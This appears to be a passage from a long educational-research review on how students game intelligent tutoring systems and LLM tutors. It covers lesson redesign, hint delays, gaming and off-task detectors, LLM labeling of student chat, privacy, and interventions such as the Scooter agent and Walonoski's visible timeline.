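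More text may also confuse students. Doddannara and colleagues ran automatic emotion detectors on a year of data from the same algebra tutor. Students were much more confused in lessons with more text unrelated to the mathematics (a correlation of 0.79). Designers may have written longer stories for harder topics, which would produce the same correlation.

Doddannara and colleagues studied emotion partly because they suspected that poor design bores students and boredom leads them to game. They found no significant link between any lesson feature and boredom, and concluded that boredom was unlikely to be the main connection between design and gaming. Their boredom detector was only moderately accurate, so it could have missed a weaker link. Boredom unrelated to these features may still lead an individual student to game.

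*An analysis of gaming behaviors in an intelligent tutoring system* (2010), however, found that student characteristics predicted gaming better than problem characteristics in six college classes that used the physics tutor Andes. These students used the software for homework and test preparation, whereas the younger students used theirs in class. That difference in setting may explain the result, or the problems in Andes may have varied less. Either way, a designer should not assume that better lessons will stop every student from gaming.

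### The redesign experiment

In *Closing the Loop*, Baker planned an experiment to test whether clearer lessons reduce gaming. Students at Hopewell High School would be randomly assigned to one of three versions of a heavily gamed algebra lesson on systems of equations. The first was the original. The second had fewer purely abstract hints and a giant arrow showing where to work next. The third had both changes and additional text to make the problems more interesting. Observers would record gaming, boredom and confusion, and tests would measure learning.

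The third version would also have tested whether interesting but irrelevant text, even if it reduced gaming, made it harder for students to apply the mathematics to new problems. Baker cites research suggesting that it can.

The experiment seems to have gone ahead. In his retrospective, written around 2011, Baker described it as under way, and a research archive lists a dataset from Hopewell for spring 2011. But no results appear to have been published. In 2013 Doddannara and colleagues, Baker among them, still wrote that only an experiment could settle whether the extra text caused the confusion they had found. So clearer lessons remain a sensible but unproven remedy for gaming. They are worth making anyway, because students who never game also benefit from knowing where to start.

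### Delays between hints

Many designers have tried to make gaming slower or impossible instead. The simplest rule is a short delay between hints, often about two seconds, to prevent the very common habit of rushing through them to the answer. *The Help Tutor*, by Roll, Aleven and McLaren, cites a study in which 30% of students' actions were fast, consecutive help requests.

*Effects of Dissuading Unnecessary Help Requests While Providing Proactive Help* (Murray and VanLehn, 2005) tested a longer delay in a calculus tutor. The researchers randomly assigned 60 students who were new to the material to two groups. In one group, the tutor waited 10 seconds before answering a help request, and the researchers told students about the delay and asked them to request help only when they really needed it. The other group got help immediately and received no such instructions. In both groups, the tutor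 also sometimes offered unrequested help when students selected a step or made a mistake.

The delay and instructions clearly reduced requests for help, which averaged 7.4 per student with them and 22.8 in the other group. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they learned. Among the 28 students with the lowest pre-test scores, those with the delay gained 4.9 points out of 28 and the others gained 1.8, a marginally significant difference (p = 0.10). The delay and instructions may have helped these weaker students learn, but 14 students in each group are too few to be sure.

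It is also impossible to tell how much the delay contributed, since the instructions alone might have reduced requests. Both groups still received some help without asking, which made the delay less harmful. A tutor that added the delay but never offered help unasked might have left more students stuck.

In a few cases, students avoided the wait by selecting a step, canceling it and selecting it again until the tutor offered help on its own. Murray and VanLehn compared this to making mistakes on purpose to get help, which they did not report seeing. Requests fell by two-thirds and the workaround was rare, so later papers overstate the result when they cite the experiment, as they often do, as proof that delays just lead students to new ways of gaming. But the students worked on only five problems, and a class that used the tutor all year would have more time to discover the trick and share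 it.

### Other rules and their costs

Another rule, aimed at guessing, has the tutor show a hint after three wrong answers, whether or not the student asks. This helps students who keep making mistakes without asking for help. But if the hint button has a delay and the automatic hint doesn't, other students can get hints fastest by entering three quick wrong answers. A designer who combines the two rules should apply the same delay to both.

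Some systems make students spend a minimum time on a problem before they can get help. The timer gives students a chance to think, but they can also wait it out without thinking. It is worst for students who have no idea how to begin, because it makes them wait for help they need right away. *A Multi-Pronged Redesign to Reduce Gaming the System*, by Li, Zou and colleagues, points to an established model of good help-seeking in which these students should ask immediately.

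A designer can also remove the answer from the last hint. This makes clicking through the hints pointless, but it leaves some honest students stuck and takes a worked example away from others. Baker, Corbett and colleagues found somewhat more gaming in algebra lessons where more hint sequences ended with the answer, but the link was only marginally significant (p = 0.09), and they had tested many features.

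Li and colleagues tried several rules together in Kupei, a learning system that Chinese students in grades 4 to 9 use at after-school centers. Some students entered random answers until earlier questions came up again, then used the answers they had seen. Others opened a practice set, quit to find the answers and returned within 10 minutes to type them in. Hiding past answers would have stopped some of this, but many students and teachers used them for review.

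The redesign limited students to 15 problems a day on the same topic and made them wait 36 hours before returning to it. It also warned students who had done badly that they had one last chance that day, and required some of them to review the material using videos or notes. The researchers compared 15 days before the change with 15 days after, for 343 students in mathematics and 345 in English.

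Gaming fell by about half in mathematics and a quarter in English. Almost all of the clear improvement came from students who had been quitting to find answers, which the rules made less convenient. Students also gamed by working through the questions until they repeated, but the fall in this kind of gaming was small enough to be chance in both subjects.

Students who had never gamed also spent more time on later practice sets. Their accuracy rose as well, so they may have been working more carefully. But accuracy also rose on the first practice set, where students answered faster than before, so they may simply have improved over the month or reached easier topics. The study had no comparison group that kept the old rules, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the redesign.

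The limits can also affect students who are trying but struggling. A student who needs a fourth practice set has to wait a day and a half, just like one who has been entering random answers. Li and colleagues suggest that the break may help struggling students, but they acknowledge that required videos could make students resent the material, and that students might leave the videos playing and do something else.

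A rule can also stop working when nobody is there to enforce it. Baker recalls that when teachers told students to stop gaming, the students typically started again as soon as the teacher walked away. They would still be frustrated with the lesson and still have access to the hint button.

### What carries over to LLM tutors

Delays and strict limits are likely to work less well with an LLM tutor. A student who has to wait can paste the problem into another chatbot, which is quicker than finding a trick in the calculus tutor or looking up the answers in Kupei. It is therefore more important to remove students' reasons for wanting the answer. The older studies suggest several ways to do that but did not test them in free conversation.

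The tutor can ask for an attempt before it helps. If a student pastes in 3(2x − 5) = 9, it might ask what they would do with the parentheses. But it is hard to decide what should count as an attempt. If anything counts, a student can type "7" and carry on, but if only a sensible step counts, a student who has no idea where to start gets no help.

It is usually safer to accept a weak attempt than to refuse it. An unnecessary first hint reveals little of the solution, while a refusal may lead the student to give up on the tutor, as many Tennessee students may have done with Khanmigo. "I don't know what the 3 is doing there" should count as an attempt, because it gives the tutor something to explain. A student who cannot say even that much should get a first hint or a worked example of a similar equation, because asking for a random guess would only teach the student to game the rule.

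Hints that increase in detail can also be used with a language model, but the developer has to define the levels, because the model otherwise often gives the whole solution. For the same equation, the tutor could first say that the 3 multiplies everything inside the parentheses, then work out 3 × 2x = 6x and ask what happens to the −5, and finally give the complete line, 6x − 15 = 9. The tutor should move to the next hint when the student is stuck, not after a set number of seconds.

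In the lesson studies, hints that referred to abstract principles and hints that did not help on later steps were both more common in lessons that students gamed. A tutor that keeps asking "What do you think you should do next?" may have the same weakness, because the question gives a lost student nothing to work with. A question about the −5 in the student's own equation is easier to answer and still leaves the student something to do. Developers can check whether the hints work by looking at how students do on the next problem that needs the same skill.

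Baker and colleagues' 2008 proposals would also work in a conversation. They recommend shorter problems, since some in the systems they studied had six to nine steps, each with its own hints. They also suggest letting students choose the next problem, or skip one and return to it later. An LLM tutor can easily offer two problems on the same skill or agree to leave a hard one until the end, so the student has a real choice but still covers the material. Earlier research they cite found that even minor choices could improve motivation and sometimes learning, so choices may be worth offering even if they do not reduce gaming.

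Teachers and developers should also compare requests for answers across questions. If one student asks for the answer to every question, the cause may be frustration, dislike of the subject or lack of time, and a teacher may need to find out which. If half the class asks for the answer to question 4 but hardly anyone asks for the answer to question 3, question 4 probably needs rewriting.

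## Detecting gaming and off-task behavior

A teacher can find a badly written question by counting requests for the answer, without knowing why any one student asked. Responding to a single student is harder, because the tutor has to infer from a few clicks or messages whether that student is gaming, off task or stuck. Detectors for intelligent tutoring systems can rank students fairly well by how often they show these behaviors, but often misjudge what a student is doing at a given moment. Language models now label chat messages about as consistently as detectors label clicks, but they also make mistakes, so their labels call for the same caution.

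### An off-task detector, step by step

Baker's 2007 paper comparing students' motives also describes a detector that identifies off-task behavior from the tutor's log alone. The data came from five studies in suburban Pittsburgh, with 429 students and 128,887 logged actions, such as answers and help requests. Observers had watched each student about eight to ten times, for 20 seconds each time, so Baker knew roughly how often each student was off task, but not during which actions.

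The detector works as follows:

1. It describes each action with 26 features, including whether the answer was right, how likely the student was to know the skill, how long the action took, and how many recent errors and help requests came before it.
2. It multiplies some of these features together, gives each product a weight and adds up the results. If the sum is above 0.5, it flags the action as off task.
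3. It divides the student's flagged actions by all their actions, which gives an estimated off-task share.

Baker's program set the weights by searching for values that brought the estimated shares as close as possible to the observed ones. It kept adding terms to the sum until the estimates for students left out of the training data got worse. The final version has six terms.

The first term does most of the work. It uses the time for each action in standard deviations above or below the average for that step, adds these up over the last three actions and over the last five, multiplies the two totals, and multiplies the result by −0.08. Suppose a student takes an average time on one step, pauses on the next for 6 standard deviations longer than usual, then rushes through three steps, each 1 standard deviation faster than usual. The last three actions total −3 and the last five total +3,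 so the term is

−0.08 × (−3) × 3 = 0.72

which is above the threshold on its own. A student who is steadily slow, by 1 standard deviation on every step, has totals of 3 and 5. The term is then −1.2, which counts strongly against a flag.

Very fast actions next to very slow ones are a better sign of off-task behavior than slowness alone. A student who takes a long time may be thinking or asking the teacher for help, but is then unlikely to race through the steps just before or after. A student who has been chatting and wants to catch up might well rush. The detector's other terms make smaller adjustments. For example, repeated help requests make a flag less likely, and careless errors on skills that most students already know make one more likely.

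A simpler detector flags every action that takes longer than 80 seconds, the best-fitting cut-off. For students left out of the training data, its estimates correlated at 0.44 with the observed shares of off-task behavior, compared with 0.55 for the six-term detector and 0.48 for that detector's first term alone. Adjusting the cut-off for how long each step normally takes made almost no difference (0.45). A developer without labeled data could therefore start with a cut-off and keep most of the accuracy. None of these correlations could come close to 1, because eight to ten short observations give only a rough idea of how often a student is off task.

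When observers had seen one student off task more than another, the full detector put the two in the same order 83% of the time. It was worse at distinguishing off-task behavior from conversation about the mathematics, which also leaves a gap in the log. Its estimates correlated with such conversation (0.16), even though students who talked more about the mathematics were not off task more often. The correlation was somewhat higher for the 80-second cut-off (0.22), a marginally significant difference. So a tutor that interrupts students after a suspicious pause will sometimes interrupt one who is getting help from a classmate.

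### Gaming detectors in new classes and lessons

In 2004, Baker, Corbett and Koedinger had already used the same design to detect gaming. Statisticians call it a latent response model because nobody directly observed the label it infers for each action.

*Detecting When Students Game The System, Across Tutor Subjects and Classroom Cohorts*, by Baker, Corbett and colleagues, describes a later version of the detector that looked specifically for students whose gaming was accompanied by poor learning. The team measured how often the detector would rank such a student above one from a comparison group, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In the lesson and classes used to build it, the detector scored 0.85 against students never seen gaming and 0.96 against students whose gaming seemed harmless.

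With a new group of students at the same schools, these scores fell to 0.76 and 0.69. The new students gamed 88% more often, but a smaller proportion of those who gamed learned poorly. Scores fell further when the lesson changed. A detector trained on the scatterplot lesson scored 0.92 there and 0.55 on a geometry lesson, even though observers had noticed no difference in how students gamed the two. The detector relied on details such as errors in pop-up menus, which meant little in the geometry lesson. *Developing a generalizable detector of when students game the system* (Baker, Corbett and colleagues, 2008) describes a later version that transferred to both new students and new lessons.

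Researchers can also write rules instead of training a model. One widely used set has 13 patterns, based on a study of how experts recognize gaming in a log. In one pattern, the student enters a wrong answer, then a similar wrong answer in the same place, then another similar answer (for example, 1, 2 and then 3). The detector labels every action in a matching sequence as gaming. Rules like these are easy to read and need no retraining. In earlier comparisons, they matched expert labels in two other learning systems better than a machine-learned detector did.

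### When good rules flagged the wrong students

A detector can agree with experts and still not predict how much students learn. In *Item Response Theory-Based Gaming Detection*, Huang, Dang and colleagues (2022) applied the 13 patterns to 129 students who used an algebra tutor. The patterns flagged 18% of actions, compared with 3.5% and 6.8% in earlier studies of other mathematics tutors. The share of flagged actions had practically no correlation with how much students learned (−0.02). In the group using the tutor's original version, students who were flagged more tended to do better on the post-test.

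The cause was the task format. The rules flagged far more actions when students chose answers from a drop-down menu than when they typed them. In the original version, menu tasks came in later units, which stronger students reached sooner, so those students saw more menus and were flagged more often.

The researchers corrected for this with item response theory, a method that test designers use to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. A student who answers hard questions correctly gets a higher ability estimate than one who answers the same number of easy ones. In the same way, a student who games where few others do gets a higher estimate of gaming tendency. The model is

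log odds of a flag = student's tendency + effect of the task format + effect of prior knowledge + effect of practice so far

where the odds are the chance of a flag divided by the chance of no flag, and the last two effects can differ between formats. The published coefficients imply that an average student has about an 11% chance of a flag on an action in a text task, 27% in a menu task and 3% in a table task. A student with flags on 20% of their actions would therefore be gaming more than average if they had mostly typed text, and less than average if they had mostly used menus.

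With the correction, gaming correlated with learning at −0.18. The researchers chose the correction by looking for a link with learning in these same data, so that result alone proves little. But the link also appeared in two later groups, with correlations of −0.20 and −0.36, compared with −0.04 and −0.29 under the plain rules. The correction worked less well for students using the original version, where the link was significant in only one of the three groups.

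Huang and colleagues treated a link between detected gaming and poor learning as a sign that a detector works. That is reasonable for choosing between detectors, but results from a detector tuned this way are not independent evidence that gaming harms learning. A student's gaming tendency is also measured relative to other students, so it would not show that a whole class is gaming.

The correction matters when comparing two versions of a tutor. Under the plain rules, a redesign appeared to increase gaming in the first group and reduce it in the second. After the correction, neither difference was significant. The apparent effects came from the versions' different proportions of menu tasks.

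### A detector sixteen years later

Software and students both change after a detector is built. In *Evaluating Gaming Detector Model Robustness Over Time*, Levin, Baker and colleagues trained detectors on Cognitive Tutor data from 2005 and tested them on data from 2021, by which time the software was called MATHia. To label the 2021 data, coders read 594 short extracts from the logs and marked 31 as gaming.

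The table shows how often each detector would rank a gaming extract above one without gaming. Again, 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Type of model | Trained and tested on 2005 data | Trained and tested on 2021 data | Trained on 2005 data, tested on 2021 data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Random forest | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.51 |
| Neural network | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.40 |
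| XGBoost | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.33 |

A decision tree makes predictions through a series of yes-or-no tests on the features. Random forests and XGBoost combine many such trees and usually predict better, as they did here when the training and test data came from the same year. On data from 16 years later, the single tree kept almost all of its accuracy, while the other three models performed at or below chance. With only 31 gaming extracts, the tree's score of 0.72 is uncertain by about 0.1 in either direction, which is too little to explain the gap.

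The XGBoost model trained on the 2005 data relied heavily on how the tutor classified wrong answers, especially whether an answer matched a known misconception. Developers had since added to the list of misconceptions, so the same wrong answer could now be classified differently. The decision tree used a wider range of features. This explanation is plausible, but Levin and colleagues could not separate the effect of the added misconceptions from the effects of other changes, such as delays between hints and new rules for how hints affect the skill estimate.

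Because the result comes from one tutor and one pair of years, it is weak evidence for preferring decision trees in general. It does strongly support rechecking any detector after the software changes, and the coders needed only about 600 extracts to expose the failure. An LLM tutor may need this check more often, because a new underlying model can change how the tutor phrases its questions and therefore how students reply.

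### How often a flag is right

Even a good detector can be wrong about most of the moments it flags, because gaming is rare. Take some invented error rates. Suppose that 3% of moments involve gaming, as in the 2004 classes, and that a detector catches 70% of these but also flags 5% of all other moments. Out of 1,000 moments:

- 30 involve gaming, and the detector flags 21 of them
- 970 do not, and the detector flags about 49 of them

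Only 21 of the 70 flags (30%) are correct, so seven out of ten responses would go to a student who was not gaming at that moment.

Real detectors can have similar problems. Meng and Lin (2026), in *Simulating Disengaged Students to Evaluate LLM-based Tutors*, checked simple rules on sessions from ASSISTments. The rules labeled a session as gaming if, for example, the student gave a wrong answer in under two seconds or went straight to the last hint on a first attempt. Two people independently labeled 100 sessions from summaries of the logs and agreed on 84. The rules had labeled 21 of those 84 as gaming, but the people had labeled only nine of the 21 that way. With so few sessions, the true share of flagged sessions that people would call gaming could be anywhere from about a quarter to nearly two-thirds.

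More worryingly, in seven of the 21 sessions, both people judged that the student was wheel-spinning, which means practicing a skill again and again without mastering it. These students made many errors and used many hints, as gaming students do. A tutor that restricted their hints would take help away from students who were trying and failing.

This limits how strongly a tutor can respond to a single flag. The response should be one that would also suit a stuck student, such as a clearer hint or an easier question on the same skill. A tutor should not lock the hint button, accuse the student or lower a grade because of one flag.

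Waiting for more evidence makes a stronger response easier to justify. If the detector's errors were independent, two flags in a row would be right about 86% of the time, assuming the student was either gaming at both moments or at neither. But the errors are not independent, because a student who reads hints unusually fast will set off the same rule every time. The true figure would lie between 30% and 86%, and the detector would catch only about half of the gaming. A summary over several weeks should be more reliable than a flag on one click, but it can still repeat the same mistake about the same student. It would give a teacher a reason to talk to the student, but it would not prove that the student was gaming.

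Students also have a reason to learn what sets off a detector once it controls how the tutor behaves. One such detector controlled Scooter, an animated character that responded to gaming. Baker and colleagues had seen students teach each other new ways to game, and warned that a detector would quickly become useless if the tutor's response rewarded students for fooling it.

### What a chat log shows

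An LLM tutor usually has no estimate of what the student knows, so it is hard to tell harmful gaming from a shortcut on familiar work. Several of the older signals remain, but they need more care:

- Reply time. An answer two seconds after a long explanation suggests that the student did not read it. A long silence may mean chatting, or work on paper.
- Message length. One-word replies are as ambiguous as the bare answers to Khanmigo, but a developer can compare them with other students' replies to the same kind of question, much as the algebra researchers corrected for menu tasks.
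- Repeated requests. Asking for the answer again after each hint is better evidence than asking once.
- Missing attempts. The student has offered no number, no step and no account of where the difficulty lies.

Chat also provides signals that clicks never did. Students say that they are bored, only want the answer, or find the tutor annoying. Many paste in whole questions. Kobler and colleagues cite this as a known habit with LLM assistants, but note that researchers have rarely measured gaming in chat systems. Pasting alone is weak evidence of gaming because it is also the quickest way to show the tutor the problem. What the student does after the first hint is stronger evidence.

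A chat tutor can ask students about their answers, unlike a detector that sees only clicks. If a student types "x = 4?", the tutor can ask how they got it. A student who was checking finished work can usually explain in a sentence. A student who can't may have guessed, or may have used a correct method without being able to explain it, so the reply is useful but inconclusive evidence.

Students who seem to be drifting off task may also be complaining. *Detecting Student Intent for Chat-Based Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2025) describes a classifier for detecting messages in which students want to change the topic, so that a mathematics tutor can move them to another activity instead of steering them back. Annotators found 69 such messages among the 806 they read (8.6%), and many of the 69 expressed frustration with the tutor.

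A classifier that never flagged anything would classify 91% of those messages correctly, so accuracy alone is a poor measure. A developer needs to know how many of the 69 it catches and how many other messages it flags by mistake. With the invented error rates from the gaming example, about 57% of flags would be correct. This share is higher than in that example because students wanted to change the topic more often than they gamed in the 2004 classes.

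### Language models as readers of student messages

Researchers increasingly use a language model to label messages and compare its labels with people's. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would produce, and 1 when they always agree.

In *From Tool to Teammate*, Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2026) came closest to detecting gaming in chat. They studied 659 sessions in which university students used a discrete mathematics tutor that gave hints and guiding questions instead of answers. Two research assistants labeled 80 sessions by whether the student mainly wanted the answer or wanted to understand, whether the topic was a concept or a procedure, and how the student reacted to guidance. A language model then labeled the same sessions,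 and AI coding agents repeatedly revised its instructions to reduce disagreements with the human labels.

On the 80 sessions used for these revisions, kappa rose to between 0.91 and 0.93. When the agents revised the instructions on 60 sessions and the researchers tested the revised instructions on the other 20, kappa averaged between 0.72 and 0.78, depending on the agent. The starting instructions had scored about 0.70, so most of the apparent improvement came from fitting the particular sessions. The best result was still below the human coders' score of 0.89 for all three labels combined. The paper describes that result as matching the coders, but it compares the model's combined score with the coders' score for student intent alone (0.78).

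The mistakes show why these messages are hard to interpret. An agent once added a rule that requests containing "prove" mean the student wants to understand. The model then treated "prove 2+2=4 for me" as a sincere request for help, and kappa fell. In the final error analysis, 38% of the errors involved sessions that people also found ambiguous, 27% involved phrases whose meaning depended on context, and 22% involved students whose aims changed during the session.

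The coders also followed an unwritten rule. They treated "I don't know" and "I'm stuck" as signs of engagement, but "just tell me the answer" as pressing for more direct help. This is sensible for a single message, and it protects students who admit confusion. But a detector that applied the rule to each message separately would miss a student who types "I don't know" until the tutor has done the whole problem. A chat detector should therefore look at the sequence of messages as well as the latest one. Chen and colleagues gave each session one set of labels, so their results do not show how well a model would do this during a conversation.

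Other studies labeled messages by type rather than looking for gaming. In *A bottom-up taxonomy of student discourse with a Socratic AI physics tutor* (2026), an expert and a language model agreed on 84% of 287 messages. The cybersecurity study *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* reached a higher kappa after eight rounds of revising the model's instructions. But each round tested 500 queries drawn at random from the same 1,500, so by the last round the researchers would already have used about 94% of the test queries to make revisions. Chen and colleagues found a drop on new sessions, which suggests that the kappa would be lower on fresh messages.

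*How Do I ...?* (2026) sorted students' questions into types such as procedural and conceptual. Experts often disagreed about the types (kappa 0.47), and language models agreed with one another slightly more (0.53). The models may share the same mistakes, so their higher agreement does not mean they are more accurate.

| Study | What the model labeled | Comparison | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Student's aim, topic and reaction to guidance | Human labels for sessions not used to revise the instructions | 0.72–0.78 |
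| *A bottom-up taxonomy of student discourse with a Socratic AI physics tutor* | Type of message | One expert, 287 messages | 0.78 |
| *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* | Type of query | Human labels, mostly reused from earlier revisions | 0.82 |
| *How Do I ...?* | Type of question | Three experts and several models together | 0.52 |

These figures are good enough to estimate how common a behavior is in a course, but less adequate for a tutor that acts on each label. High agreement also doesn't show that the labels identify students who are failing to learn, which the expert rules failed to do in the algebra tutor. A developer can test this by checking whether students the model labels as answer-seeking do worse on a later unassisted test than other students who started at the same level.

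### Privacy and unequal errors

Baker's off-task detector used no audio, video or screen recordings, mainly because most schools had no microphones or eye trackers. This also meant that the software collected data only on students' actions in the tutor. Chat logs reveal more, because a student who drifts off topic may write about family, health or a classmate. If another company ran the classifier, it would receive those messages too.

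A developer can reduce the risk by deleting the text soon after labeling it and keeping only what the tutor needs, such as the number of requests since the last attempt. Labels such as "gaming" should not carry over to a student's next course, because they may often be wrong.

Storing less data makes a detector harder to check. Khan Academy's tutor Khanmigo classifies requests when students bring in problems from outside. According to *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* (2026), the developers test that classifier on 794 real requests, none with images, because they do not store images. This protects students who photograph their homework, but it means the test does not measure how well the classifier handles those requests. One compromise is to ask a small group of students and parents for permission to keep complete conversations for testing.

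Detectors may also make more errors with some groups of students than with others. Neither Baker nor Levin and colleagues compared error rates by first language, disability or ethnicity, and Baker's five studies included no gifted or special-needs students. The rates may well differ, because a student who reads slowly, uses a screen reader or translates each hint will have unusual response times, and a student writing in a second language may send shorter chat messages and paste more text. The weaker results with a new group of students at the same Pittsburgh schools show that a detector can lose accuracy even when the students seem similar.

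In the base-rate example, if the detector falsely flagged 10% of ordinary moments in one group instead of 5%, only about 18% of its flags in that group would be right, compared with 30% elsewhere. To have a good chance of finding a difference that large, a developer would need people to label roughly 430 moments without gaming from each group, and more if many came from the same students. A large provider could manage that. A single school could instead ask teachers to review a sample of flags and note which students the detector repeatedly flags by mistake.

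## Responding when a student is gaming

Many students flagged for gaming are not gaming, so a tutor's response also has to suit a student who is merely stuck. Researchers have tried tutors that show displeasure, assign extra exercises on the step the student skipped, display a record of the student's behavior, give advice on using help, or alert the teacher. One program reduced gaming without a clear overall gain in learning, and another raised learning without reducing gaming.

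### Extra exercises and an angry cartoon

Baker, Corbett and colleagues tested the best-known response in *Adapting to When Students Game an Intelligent Tutoring System* (2006). They added Scooter, a cartoon dog, to the scatterplot lesson from their 2004 study. Scooter looked happy and occasionally offered praise while a student worked normally. When the detector flagged gaming, the response depended on whether the student had reached the answer yet:

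- Before the student had the answer, Scooter looked sad and then increasingly angry, and a short message told the student to work carefully.
- Once the student had reached the right answer by gaming, Scooter set extra exercises on the material that the student had skipped.

The exercises had three levels. A student who answered correctly could return to the problem, and one who answered wrongly moved on to the next level.

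*The Effects of an Interactive Software Agent on Student Affective Dynamics*, by Rodrigo, Baker and colleagues, explains why the agent used an angry face and exercises. The angry face imitated a human tutor, who would probably lose patience with a student who guessed every number from 1 to 38. It also let the teacher see who had been gaming recently. The exercises gave students a second chance to learn the step and meant that gaming no longer saved any work.

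In American classes, observers saw 33% of students gaming without Scooter and 18% with it (p = 0.07). These figures imply about 50 students in each group, so the difference is roughly eight students. A 95% confidence interval would run from a fall of about 32 percentage points to a rise of about one.

The students who still gamed did so about as often as before (14% of the time, compared with 17%) and showed no sign of gaming less after Scooter responded to them. Koedinger, Aleven and colleagues, who review several such experiments in *In vivo experiments on whether supporting metacognition in intelligent tutoring systems yields robust learning*, suggest that Scooter's mere presence may have discouraged some students from starting to game.

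Average learning gains did not differ reliably between the two versions. Encouragingly, the third of students who received the most exercises gained 46 points and caught up with their classmates by the post-test. Without Scooter, students who frequently gamed in the harmful way gained only 20 points and fell further behind.

That comparison probably overstates the benefit of the exercises. The researchers defined the groups after the experiment, using the top third of all students with Scooter but the top half of harmful gamers without it. The second group is narrower and may have contained more extreme cases. The first group was also only about 17 of 50 students, and the two versions of the tutor ran at different times. The exercises may well have helped, since students who gamed a lot would not normally catch up, but the size of the benefit is unknown.

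There is less evidence for having the agent show anger. Students who saw Scooter look angry more often learned neither more nor less than the others. Nobody tested the exercises without the angry face, so it may have helped, but it also risked harming rapport. American students who received many of Scooter's responses liked the character significantly less than those who received few, and some complained that it stopped them from finishing their problems.

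### Scooter in a Philippine school

Rodrigo and colleagues later tested how Scooter affected students' feelings. They studied 126 students aged about 12 to 14 at a large high school in Quezon City. Of these, 64 used the scatterplot lesson with Scooter and 62 used it without. Two observers each recorded every student's apparent feelings 24 times during an 80-minute session.

| Feeling | Share of observations without Scooter | Share of observations with Scooter |
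|---|---|---|
| Confusion | 47.2% | 52.3% |
| Engaged concentration | 43.5% | 37.2% |
| Boredom | 6.0% | 6.6% |
| Delight | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| Frustration | 0.4% | 0.3% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Frustration was so rare in both groups that Scooter clearly did not upset the class as a whole. But the results do not rule out a fall in concentration of as much as 14 percentage points. The observers also mixed up confusion and concentration more often than any other two states.

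Scooter did not relieve boredom either. In both groups, a student who was bored at one observation tended to be bored again three minutes later. Koedinger and colleagues report that bored students were about twice as likely as others to begin gaming in the next three minutes, so a response that leaves students bored may not remove one of the causes of gaming.

The Filipino students liked Scooter. On a scale from 1 to 6, they gave an average of 5.6 to the statement that it genuinely cared about their learning, and they did not find it irritable. Students who received more exercises liked it no less than the others. Rodrigo and colleagues suggest that the students may have seen Scooter as a helpful authority rather than a displeased one, or may have enjoyed the novelty, since animated characters of this kind were rare in Philippine software.

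But students with Scooter gamed more, 18.8% of the time compared with 12.0% (p = 0.05). Many said they had gamed on purpose to get the exercises, which they regarded as help. The true increase could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 14 percentage points. The measure was also weaker than in the American study, because the detector that triggered Scooter's responses was also used to measure gaming. The American team had used human observers to avoid this problem.

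The learning benefit did not reappear. Students who received two to four extra exercises gained 52 points on average, those who received five or more gained 36, and those who received none or one gained 31. These differences could be due to chance, and across all students the number of exercises barely correlated with learning (−0.06). The best evidence for extra exercises is therefore still a subgroup result from one American study.

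If students game the tutor to get an exercise, it should let them ask for one. A student who wants more practice with scatterplots could then request it, and there would be less reason for the tutor to give exercises in response to fast clicking.

### What extra work costs

Rodrigo and colleagues call Scooter's exercises "fail-soft", meaning that mistakes by the detector do little damage. Students who know the skill can answer quickly and move on, and those who don't can use the practice. This is a good argument for using exercises rather than penalties such as locking the hint button.

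The exercises still take time and patience. *When the Finish Line Moves*, a 2026 study of digital mathematics assignments, compared two groups of students who got an early problem wrong. One group immediately received extra corrective practice, while the other had the same assignment from teachers who did not use that feature. Students with the extra practice did better on the next problem but were less likely to finish the assignment.

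One explanation in that study is that students quit because the extra practice made the end of the assignment seem further away. The teachers who used the feature may have differed from other teachers in other ways, so the extra practice may not have caused students to quit. The risk is still plausible, and it matters more with language models, which can produce new exercises without limit. A tutor can reduce it by replacing a later question on the same skill with the extra one, so the total stays the same.

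### Warnings and a visible record

A tutor can also comment on gaming without assigning more work. *Visual Feedback for Gaming Prevention in Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Walonoski, 2006) describes two kinds of feedback built for ASSISTments, the practice system from the survey of students' motives.

One intervention was a pop-up warning. The software counted a question as gamed if the student gave three wrong answers in a row or opened the last hint. After three such questions, it showed a carefully worded message the next time the student tried to answer or asked for a hint. The count went down only when the student completed whole problems without these behaviors.

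About 19% of students received a warning about hints and 31% received one about guessing. Students mostly carried on as before. After a warning about hints, the next recorded action was another hint request 88% of the time (71% after a student's first warning). After a warning about guessing, the next action was another answer about 92% of the time, and 55% of those answers were wrong.

Walonoski concluded that students ignored the warnings, which is probably right but not certain. The warning about hints appeared when a student clicked for a hint, but the log shows no request just before it, so some of the 88% may be the original click going through after the student closed the message. The figures for guessing are even harder to interpret, because even a student who stops to think after a warning has to enter an answer next.

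The other kind of feedback was a timeline that stayed on the screen throughout the session. Each action added a colored point: green for a correct answer, yellow for a hint, and red for a wrong answer or a last hint. The points ran from left to right, with wider gaps for slower actions. Guessing produced a long run of red. Clicking through hints produced a row of yellow, a sharp drop to red, and then a jump to green when the student typed the answer.

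The timeline didn't include accusations or restrict what students could do, so they had no rule to get around. But it relied on students knowing that a teacher could see it. Walonoski compared the intended effect to the Panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching. That is an uncomfortable model for a tutor that depends on students admitting what they don't understand. A long run of red could equally come from honest mistakes, and a student who made them may not want classmates to see it.

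Walonoski and Heffernan (2006) report in *Prevention of Off-Task Gaming Behavior in Intelligent Tutoring Systems* that teachers liked the timeline and that combining it with the warnings seemed to reduce gaming. Walonoski's thesis gives the figures behind that claim. Some classes had the warnings and timeline only at first, and others had them only later. The table shows the average gaming score per day, which rises with each question the student games and falls with each problem done properly.

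| Order | Students | Before the switch | After the switch | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback on, then off | 70 | 3.6 | 0.8 | −78% |
| Feedback off, then on | 57 | 6.2 | 1.8 | −71% |

Gaming fell sharply in both groups, including the one that lost the feedback. It fell by more points in the group where the feedback was switched on, a marginally significant difference (p = 0.08), but that group started with a much higher gaming score and so had further to fall. In percentage terms, its gaming fell slightly less than the other group's.

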